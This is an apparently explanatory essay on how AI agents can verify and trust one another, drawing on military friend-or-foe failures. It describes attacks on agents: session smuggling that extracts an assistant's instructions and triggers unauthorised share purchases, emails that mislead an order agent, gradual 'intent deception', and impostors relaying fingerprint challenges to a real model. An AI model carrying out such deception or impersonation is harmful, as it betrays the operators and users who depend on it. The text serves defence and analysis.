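| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

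Four models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85% when the scripted teammate was reliable. The two smaller models cut theirs much less. Chen also found that trust recovered more slowly than it formed. Models reduced their checking within a few games if the teammate had a clean record. If the teammate began with a mistake, they reduced it only gradually, and most didn't reach the full reduction within eleven games. Sonnet doesn't fit this pattern well, since its average checking was practically the same with or without the early mistake.

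Mistakes could also undo trust that had already formed. When the teammate was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game, nearly twice as many as with a reliable teammate. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the teammate that made the mistakes after two in a row at the start, but only 24% when the two came four games apart. An even spread of checks across the four puzzles would give about the same 24%. A hostile agent that misbehaved only occasionally might therefore arouse less suspicion than an honest one with a brief fault.

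Constant suspicion worked badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the most, and 99% of its agents' deaths happened because nobody volunteered. Across the scenarios with mistakes, its agents survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. This result depends on rules that penalize hesitation, and Chen doesn't recommend a single level of trust for all settings. The puzzles were simple arithmetic, each scenario had only five to ten runs, and the scripted teammate made mistakes but never tried to deceive anyone.

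Even so, the results are a reason not to treat "friend" as a lasting label. The models reduced their checks because of a teammate's record, which was a good guide in the game because the script didn't react to anything the other agents wrote. A real agent's record is tied to its key, but its behaviour also depends on what it has just read. The order agent may send ten thousand proper requests and then be misled by an email.

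Suppose the stock agent checks every request from a stranger but only 15% of those from the order agent, the same reduction as GPT-5.1's. If the order agent then sends ten harmful requests, the chance that none gets checked is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The stock agent will probably notice something by the tenth request, but the first has an 85% chance of getting through unchecked. If that first request is for a £50,000 payment, noticing a later one won't prevent the loss. It would be safer to decide how much to check based on the damage a request could do, and to use the sender's record only for requests that could do little damage.

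*Security of Internet of Agents* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on networks of agents, describes a deliberate version of this problem, which it calls intent deception. An agent states a legitimate purpose to gain access, behaves well for a while, then gradually starts looking for secrets. The survey proposes continuous authentication, in which the questioner keeps comparing an agent's behaviour with its task and its past behaviour instead of relying on one check at the start. This should catch abrupt changes, but an agent that shifts slowly enough may never differ much from its recent behaviour.

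### Permissions for each task

Limiting what an agent may do is more dependable than predicting when it will go wrong. If the stock agent's software shows the order agent only the stock levels of items in the order it is handling, the customer's question about other customers gets no answer. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so persuasive wording in an email can't change it.

Default permissions are often far broader. Security MEA reports that another Unit 42 investigation found an agent on Google's Vertex AI with default permissions so wide that anyone who took it over could read all the stored data in a customer's project. Segal also lists a permission broader than necessary among the things that went wrong at Binance.

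An agent's permissions should also change with its work. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent that monitors the environment needs only non-sensitive sensor data. If its operator later assigns it to confidential mapping, it should prove its identity again and receive new permissions. Pillar Security's *Agent Session Smuggling and A2A Identity Impersonation* recommends issuing a narrowly limited token each time one agent hands work to another.

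A stricter rule would limit each request to what everyone behind it is allowed to do. The customer may not see other customers' orders, so a request that began with the customer's email couldn't access them either, whichever agent made it. But it is difficult to work out where a request began. Charlie rewrote the attacker's instruction in its own words, and a model that has read ten emails may draw on all of them in one request. To be safe, the software could treat everything the order agent writes after opening a customer's email as the customer's request. But the order agent reads such emails all day, so it would soon have no more access than a customer.

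Narrow permissions also can't prevent misuse of a permission the job requires. An agent that pays suppliers has to be able to send money, so someone could exploit that permission by sending it a false invoice.

### Checks on each action

Permissions are set in advance, but a system can also check each action when the agent attempts it. Agent Trust Infrastructure's policy checks do this for databases, with mixed results in its simulation. Unit 42 recommends that a person approve every sensitive action through a channel that the language model can't influence, such as a notification on the user's phone. This would probably have prevented the purchase of the ten shares, because a user who had asked for a news briefing would have questioned a request to buy stock.

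Requiring approval for payments and purchases would not have prevented the leak, because the financial assistant gave away its instructions in ordinary conversation. Unit 42 suggests context grounding, in which the software records the purpose of the user's request at the start and ends the conversation if the other agent's messages stray from it. That would catch a research assistant that abruptly asked about share purchases. Clarifying questions are harder to judge, since an honest research assistant asks them too.

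Human approval also works only for a small number of decisions. Someone who has to approve 200 actions a day will soon stop reading them, so an operator has to reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

### Testing agents against their declared skills

Operators can also test an agent before they admit it. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, open-source software that reads an agent's declared skills and checks whether the agent keeps to them. Red Hat's example is a weather agent whose card lists one skill, looking up current conditions in cities. AgentTrust asks it three kinds of question:

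- questions it should answer, such as the weather in Paris;
- requests it should refuse, such as scheduling a meeting;
- near misses, such as how much snow fell in Boston last winter, which is about weather but not about current conditions.

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the agent's internal logs are available, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. If the weather agent uses its weather tool for a question outside its scope, AgentTrust halves the score for that reply. If an agent uses a tool it never declared, even once, AgentTrust sets its entire trust score to zero.

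Logs can show misconduct that is not visible in an agent's replies. An agent might politely refuse to schedule a meeting after using an undeclared tool, and someone grading only the reply would give it full marks. The opposite can also happen. An agent asked about the weather in Tokyo might describe the city's climate from memory without looking anything up. Red Hat found that violations clustered around the near misses, though it gives no figures.

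AgentTrust runs each test question separately, so it would miss an attack that develops over a conversation. It would also have trouble catching the financial assistant's share purchase if buying shares was one of the assistant's declared skills. Red Hat acknowledges that the model acting as judge may have the same blind spots as the agent, and that agents with dozens of tools are harder to test. AgentTrust also detects violations only after they happen, though Red Hat aims to prevent them in real time later. A good score describes how the agent behaved during the test, and what the agent reads afterwards could change its behavior.

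Such tests are still useful for catching agents and add-ons that are harmful from the start. Red Hat cites an audit that found that 12% of the skills on the OpenClaw marketplace were malicious, and Unit 42 advises companies to check the behaviour of third-party skills before installing them. Red Hat also lists session smuggling among "real incidents", but Unit 42 had only demonstrated it.

All these measures add to existing protocols. Yao, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agent Network*, argue that such additions can't fully guarantee trust between agents, because most existing protocols were designed for individual agents. They want designers to build trust into how agents coordinate from the start. They may be right about networks that nobody has built yet, but a company that already uses A2A can narrow its agents' permissions now.

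### Is identity still worth checking?

Verifying the order agent's identity may seem to have little point if the stock agent must still restrict it, check its requests and, as Microsoft Research advises, treat its messages as untrusted, since the stock agent could apply the same checks to a stranger. The evidence partly supports this objection. Valid signatures would have made the false warning on Microsoft's platform more convincing, and knowing exactly which research assistant it was talking to would not have made the financial assistant any safer.

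But permissions still depend on checking identity. The stock agent can't show stock levels to the order agent and withhold them from the public unless it can tell the two apart. Checking identity also reduces the number of people who can attempt an attack, because outsiders have to mislead a member first instead of sending requests straight to the stock agent. They can easily mislead the order agent, which reads whatever customers send, but a payroll agent that reads only internal timesheets is much harder to reach.

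Removing a member also requires identifying them. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*, reports that Binance decommissioned the affected engineers' credentials after the theft. It could leave the other credentials in place only because it knew whom each one belonged to. Chen's results suggest a similar benefit for agents that adjust their own trust. After a teammate made one early mistake, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that teammate, up from 7% with no history, while Opus and Sonnet spread theirs over the whole team. An agent can focus its checks this way only if it can recognise the same teammate later.

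Holding someone responsible requires a record of who sent what. On Microsoft's platform, no single agent could see that the questions about Bob's owner had started with the attacker. Signed and logged messages would let an investigator trace the questions from Bob back through Charlie to the attacker. The investigator would still have to infer that one message caused the next, because a signature shows who sent a message but not why. If the record covered only what agents signed, Charlie's owner might get the blame.

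Cancelling a certificate also doesn't remove the text that misled the agent. The manufacturer could shut down its order agent after the leak and start a new copy with a new key. If the customer's email is still in the inbox, the new copy may read it and ask the stock agent the same question. To prevent this, the manufacturer needs a record of what its agents read as well as what they sign.

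## Missing answers, friendly fire and recognition by behaviour

An agent that doesn't answer a challenge may be an impostor without a key, or a legitimate agent whose software has crashed. The same doubt arises when an aircraft's transponder doesn't reply. At least twice since 2003, air defences have shot down a jet from their own side after getting no friendly answer.

### What silence means

Suppose an interrogator picks up 100 contacts, 90 of them friendly and 10 hostile. No hostile aircraft has a key, so none can answer correctly. If 95% of the friends answer, an average of 4.5 friends stay silent, along with all 10 hostile aircraft. The share of friends among the silent contacts is

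4.5 / (4.5 + 10) ≈ 31%

Now suppose a fault cuts the proportion of friends that answer to 50%. There are 45 silent friends, and the share becomes

45 / (45 + 10) ≈ 82%

With *F* friends, *H* hostile aircraft and a proportion *a* of friends that answer, the share is *F*(1 − *a*) / (*F*(1 − *a*) + *H*). The table shows how quickly it rises as the equipment gets worse:

| Friends that answer | Silent friends | Silent hostile aircraft | Friends among the silent |
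|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9 | 10 | 8% |
| 95% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 80% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 82% |
| None | 90 | 10 | 90% |

In the last row, silence provides no evidence either way, because 90% is the proportion of friends among all the contacts. A valid answer is equally good evidence of a friend at every answer rate above zero, so the fault weakens only conclusions about silent aircraft.

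The share of silent contacts that are friendly depends on the mix of aircraft as well as on the equipment. If 50 of the 100 contacts were hostile and 95% of friends answered, only about 5% of the silent contacts would be friends. A crew that wrongly believed all friendly aircraft had gone home would estimate that share at zero, however unreliable its equipment was.

Repeating the challenge helps when interference blocks a friend's answer, but not when the friend's transponder is broken. If interference independently blocks one answer in 20, an average of 0.225 friends will miss two challenges in a row, and they will make up about 2% of the contacts that are silent both times. If broken transponders cause all the missing answers, friends will still make up 31% of the silent contacts.

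If the airspace also contains 200 neutral airliners, which have no military key, the original 95% answer rate leaves 214.5 silent contacts on average, of which fewer than 5% are hostile. Most strangers that contact a company's agents likewise have no key but are not hostile.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. One destroyed its target just after the two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings.

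The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's group, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. Its crew took no part in planning that evening's strike by the carrier's aircraft on Yemen's Houthi rebels. The Houthis retaliated with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected. According to Marine Corps Times, commanders then reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships, which surprised the cruiser's captain.

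The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Sometimes the display showed old data or left out Mode 5 replies. At other times the IFF data didn't match the radar tracks the ships shared. The sailors at the consoles didn't know the system wasn't working that night, because reports of the faults had not properly reached the people who needed them.

Other sources of information were also unreliable. The Link 16 network, which shows friendly forces' positions, went down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

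Marine Corps Times reports that observers on the Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown" rather than "friendly", which was correct for aircraft whose answers hadn't reached the operators. But the crew had little reason to think an unknown contact might be friendly if they believed no friendly aircraft were still flying, and the crew identified the first jet as a Houthi cruise missile.

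Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain, an officer overseeing the fight, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire at it.

The investigators blamed people as well as equipment. They concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the incident to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention the IFF faults.

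That omission is hard to justify. According to the investigation, a working IFF system would have identified the jets. The fault was not confined to one ship, and a Navy officer told reporters that similar IFF problems existed "across the board". Since the incident, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system on many of its warships, although that sum covers more than IFF. Still, a crew that knew its IFF was broken could have checked with the carrier before firing.

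### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

The fault on the Gettysburg was in the interrogating equipment. Early on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. In that case, the fault was more likely in the Tornado's own transponder.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) reported that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, based on how it was flying. The classification criteria were broad enough to cover many kinds of missile from around the world. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no response. Its crew, who thought a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

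The British board of inquiry thought a power failure was the most likely reason the Tornado did not answer. It also found that the battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that could have provided a second check. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had less access to the wider air picture. According to the board, the Tornado would probably have survived if the battery's crew had waited, because the system would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

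The Patriot crew had two pieces of evidence that the target was a missile, its flight path and its failure to answer. Together they looked stronger than they were. An anti-radiation missile would not answer, but neither would a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder, and the criteria were so broad that such an aircraft's flight path might also match.

Even a rare coincidence becomes likely if it has enough chances to happen. The US Defense Science Board's 2005 report *Patriot System Performance* estimated that, with 41,000 coalition sorties and 60 deployed Patriot units, the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million led to a dangerous misidentification, a few million would produce several. The board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, and that crews had learned to trust the Patriot's software because the system operated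 largely automatically.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz

Two incidents in the 2026 war with Iran show that the public may learn little about IFF's part in a loss. On 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones, according to *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US military's Middle East command. All six crew members survived.

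Early rumours blamed a ground-based missile system. Rogoway (2026), writing for TWZ, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired three missiles, but couldn't independently confirm it. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions* (2026) describes footage that seems to show a close-range attack. If the footage is genuine, the Kuwaiti pilot may have been near enough to recognise the aircraft by sight. Whether the pilot made a mistake or attacked deliberately remained unclear. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* (2026) reports that three Iranian pilots later claimed their own raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. They made the claim on Iranian state television, with their faces hidden, and had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

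The F/A-18 and the F-15E both carry IFF. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) suggests wrong codes or a malfunction as possible reasons IFF didn't prevent the attack. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asks whether all three F-15s could have failed to answer. If each jet independently had a 5% chance of a fault, all three would fail together about once in 8,000 times, so a shared cause, such as wrong codes in all three jets or a fault in the Kuwaiti interrogator, is much more plausible. All three may also have answered correctly, or nobody may have challenged them.

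The loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 is even less clear. Its pilot ejected and survived. Pitas and Lang (2026), in *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*, report that a preliminary US assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. A full investigation is under way. Associated Press' *US military says F-16 went down in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026) adds that the Pentagon will now use that phrase instead of "friendly fire". Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, also notes that the military's statement left open whether anything had hit the jet. However, Abraham (2026), in *Why modern militaries still shoot down their own aircraft*, reports that an unnamed official confirmed to the Associated Press that American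 forces had fired on it.

*US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026), an article for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, relays a New York Times report that a second F-16 may have been aiming at an Iranian cruise missile. Its pilot may not have realised that the aircraft had locked onto the other jet instead. If so, the pilot could have identified the missile correctly and still fired at a friend, without a missing answer playing any part. None of these accounts establishes whether either aircraft sent or answered an IFF challenge.

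### What to do with an unknown agent

Software that checks credentials often reduces the outcome to yes or no. A "no" can mean that the other party has no credential, that its signature is invalid or that the check never ran. A stock-checking agent that gets only "no" can't tell whether it is dealing with a customer, an impostor or a colleague whose certificate has just expired.

Reporting these outcomes separately would let the stock agent treat an unknown sender as unknown. It could answer the sender's questions about public prices, withhold the stock figures and offer another way to prove membership. An invalid signature deserves more attention, but it does not justify an attack like the one in the NATO group's scenario, where Blue-17 destroyed a colleague because of an invalid signature.

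A check that never ran provides no evidence about the sender. If the stock agent's clock jumps forward by a day, all its colleagues' hourly certificates seem to have expired, and a thousand honest colleagues look like strangers to it. The Gettysburg's crew had a similar problem, and nobody had told them that the cause was on their own ship.

An operator can expose this kind of fault by having a test agent known to be genuine answer a challenge every minute. If it suddenly fails, a fault in the checking software is more likely than a disloyal agent. The operator can also watch the proportion of colleagues that pass. A sudden drop from 95% to 50% suggests a fault in something they share, and by the earlier figures, most of the silent contacts may now be friends. The warning has to reach the person or program making the decisions. On the Gettysburg, several people knew about the IFF faults,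 but the sailors who needed to know that night did not.

A faulty checker can also let everyone in, as happened with the software upgrade that silently stopped enforcing a token standard. Operators therefore need a second test agent with a deliberately invalid credential, which the checker should always reject.

How to respond to silence depends on the cost of being wrong. Let *p* be the chance that a silent agent is a friend, *C*₁ the cost of acting against a friend, and *C*₂ the cost of failing to act against an enemy. Acting makes sense on average only if

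*p* × *C*₁ < (1 − *p*) × *C*₂

Suppose *p* is 82%, as in the example with the fault. If refusing a friend's request for stock figures wastes £2 of work, the expected cost of refusing is £1.64. If giving the figures to a competitor would cost £500, the expected cost of agreeing is £90. The stock agent should therefore refuse, even though the other agent is probably a friend.

If shutting down the other agent would destroy £2,000 of work when that agent is a friend, the expected cost of doing so is £1,640. Even if leaving an enemy running would cost another £500, the expected cost of leaving the agent running is only £90. The same evidence therefore justifies refusing the request but not shutting down the agent that made it.

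Air defences often lack this middle course because a real missile will hit them if they wait, but most software agents can wait. An agent defending a computer on a battlefield may sometimes have to act within seconds, but even then it can isolate a suspect instead of erasing it, so its operator can undo a mistake. A wrongly isolated agent also needs a way to object, and someone with the authority to release it needs to be listening. The Super Hornet crews used their radio, but almost five minutes passed without an order to stop.

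The F-16 theory also suggests checking the target again immediately before acting. A program can correctly identify a hostile agent and then isolate a friendly one, perhaps because the host machine has meanwhile reassigned the hostile agent's process number to the friendly agent. A second check would catch this. Mode 5's final question before firing serves a similar purpose.

### Falling back on appearance

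If an aircraft doesn't answer, Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify it by sight before firing, according to The Aviationist. This doesn't require the other aircraft to cooperate, but it can fail in other ways.

In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq challenged a pair of helicopters by IFF and didn't get a reliable friendly response. They flew past for a closer look, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. The helicopters were American Black Hawks, and all 26 people on board died. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) recalls the case in its account of the losses over Kuwait. Abraham notes that a later review by the US Government Accountability Office found a chain of failures in command, communication and coordination as well as in identification.

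The visual check should have corrected the IFF failure, but by the time the pilots made it, the missing answer had already suggested that the helicopters were hostile. Two checks give much less protection than they seem to if the result of one influences how people interpret the other. The Patriot battery and the Gettysburg also resorted to judging an aircraft by its apparent behaviour, and both mistook a jet for a missile.

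Researchers have developed several methods for recognising language models and agents by how they write text, make requests and use websites, much as an aircraft can be recognised by its wings and flight path. These methods are called fingerprinting. A behavioural fingerprint is a statistical resemblance, unlike the cryptographic fingerprints used in attestation, which identify an exact file.

### Recognising a model by its writing

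The simplest method is to train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell which of several models wrote a text. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. Their classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of texts it had not seen in training, compared with 20% for guessing.

Much of the difference between the models' text was in how often each model used particular words. The differences remained when another language model rewrote, translated or summarised the text, which suggests that the models differed in content as well as wording. An agent's operator therefore couldn't reliably hide which model the agent used just by having a second model rephrase every message.

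A questioner can learn more by choosing what the model writes about. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) sent applications a few questions chosen because different models answer them in characteristic ways. With as few as eight questions, it identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. It worked even when the application gave the model standing instructions the questioner didn't know, or had it consult documents before replying.

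This is rather like an IFF challenge, in that the answer to a question indicates who gave it. But no secret is involved, and the model answers as it would answer anybody. The questioner also has to trust its reference collection. A classifier trained on a fixed list of models will assign a newer model to whichever entry it most resembles, unless its designers include a "none of these" option. Several of the models in these experiments are already obsolete, so users of the method have to keep collecting new examples.

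The same model can also behave differently depending on who hosts it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared text from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with text generated from the weights Meta had published. For 11 services, the text differed by more than chance would explain. A host might have compressed the model to save money or adjusted it in some other way. A questioner who treated any such difference as evidence of an impostor would have rejected all 11, although each may have been running a version of the model it advertised.

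### Recognising agents that browse the web

A website may receive very little of what an agent writes, but it can record how the agent moves around the site. Xu and Li's trial of visitor classification, which averaged 95.8% accuracy, used 720 visits to a shopping site. Twelve people, six kinds of script and three kinds of AI agent carried out three shopping tasks. The researchers recorded 40 features available to a website, then tested their classifiers on tasks left out of the training data.

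Testing on new tasks matters because a classifier might have learned only the sequence of pages that a particular purchase requires. But three kinds of agent are far too few to represent all the agents that visit real websites, and the trial didn't test whether the classifier could identify which company's agent was visiting or who had sent it.

The available evidence also depends on how an agent connects. An agent that operates a browser produces clicks, scrolling and pauses, while one that sends requests directly gives the site much less evidence. Xu and Li found that agents can use nearly all the same routes as people and ordinary programs, so their patterns overlap. They suggest that companies that see a wide range of web traffic may be best able to build reliable classifiers. Cloudflare, for example, already combines known fingerprints, checks on the visitor's browser and machine learning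 to estimate how likely a request is to be automated.

### Can models recognise their own kind?

An outside classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, but a language-model agent that meets an unfamiliar agent might rely on its own impression of whether the other writes the way it does.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave models summaries of news articles and asked them to identify their own. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 distinguished its own text from that of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after further training on 500 examples. As a model got better at recognising its own text, it tended to rate that text more highly than human judges did. Self-recognition would therefore be a poor basis for friend-or-foe checks, since an agent might favour a rival firm's agent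 merely because both run on the same model.

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, came closer to a friend-or-foe test. They had each model write "security questions" whose answers would let it recognise itself. Several models answered the questions, and the model that wrote them then had to pick out its own answer. The researchers found no model that could do this consistently. Models tended to pick the answer they rated best, whoever had written it, so a friend-or-foe check of this kind could favour a capable enemy over a real friend.

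More recent models did not do much better. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on recognising their own text and on naming the model that wrote a given text. They rarely beat chance, and only four ever named themselves as the author. The models strongly favoured GPT and Claude as answers, perhaps because these names appear so often in their training data.

These results don't completely contradict the earlier ones. The 73.5% came from particular models, a particular kind of text and a small set of alternatives, and training clearly improved performance. A trained classifier can also identify a text's source from information that the model that wrote it can't use. In practice, though, an agent's own judgement that a stranger is "one of us" is very weak evidence. The models in these studies are no longer current, so newer ones may do better, but better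 recognition would still identify only the model.

### Imitation and allegiance

A model's habits come mainly from its training, so everyone who uses the model gets them, including competing firms. An operator's standing instructions may add others, such as a greeting or a fixed way of laying out orders. A questioner might learn to associate these with a certain company, but a competitor could copy them after receiving a few of the company's messages.

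An impostor may not need to imitate Claude to pass as an agent that runs on it. It can rent access to Claude and send the real model's answers. The fingerprint will then be genuine, but it will identify only the model that wrote the text, not the sender. An impostor can also use another model for its own planning and forward only the fingerprinting questions to Claude, much as the MiGs in the South African story forwarded their challenges. To imitate a model it can't rent, an impostor could train another one on examples of that model's writing. Xu and Li point out that scripts can also pass as AI agents by using the browser software designed for agents.

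A behavioural fingerprint gives weaker protection against imitation than even the fixed codes of early IFF. An enemy had to intercept a code before repeating it, and the code changed from time to time. A model's habits are visible in every message, and its developer can't easily change them after a leak.

Developers can train a model to give a particular reply to a secret, unusual phrase. Someone who knows the phrase can then test whether a service is running a copy of that model. Each phrase is safe to use only once with an untrusted party, who can record the reply and reuse it. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, reduced this problem by putting 24,576 such pairs into one small model without making it less useful. The pairs form a codebook of one-time challenges, which works well for its intended purpose of helping developers find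 unauthorised copies of their models. But every copy contains the same codebook, including a thief's, so a correct reply shows that a copy is running and not that its operator is a friend.

Behaviour can still help show that something has changed. If an agent has a valid certificate that names one model but suddenly writes like another, its operator may have replaced the model, or a thief may be using its key. But if such changes are rare, most alarms may be false. Suppose a pool has 1,000 agents, somebody has secretly swapped the models in 10 of them, and a fingerprinting test classifies both swapped and unswapped agents correctly 95% of the time. On average, it will flag 9.5 of the swapped agents and 49.5 of the other 990, so about 84% of the alarms will be false. It is therefore better to respond to an alarm by asking the agent for a fresh attestation, which might settle the matter in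 seconds, than by cancelling its certificate.
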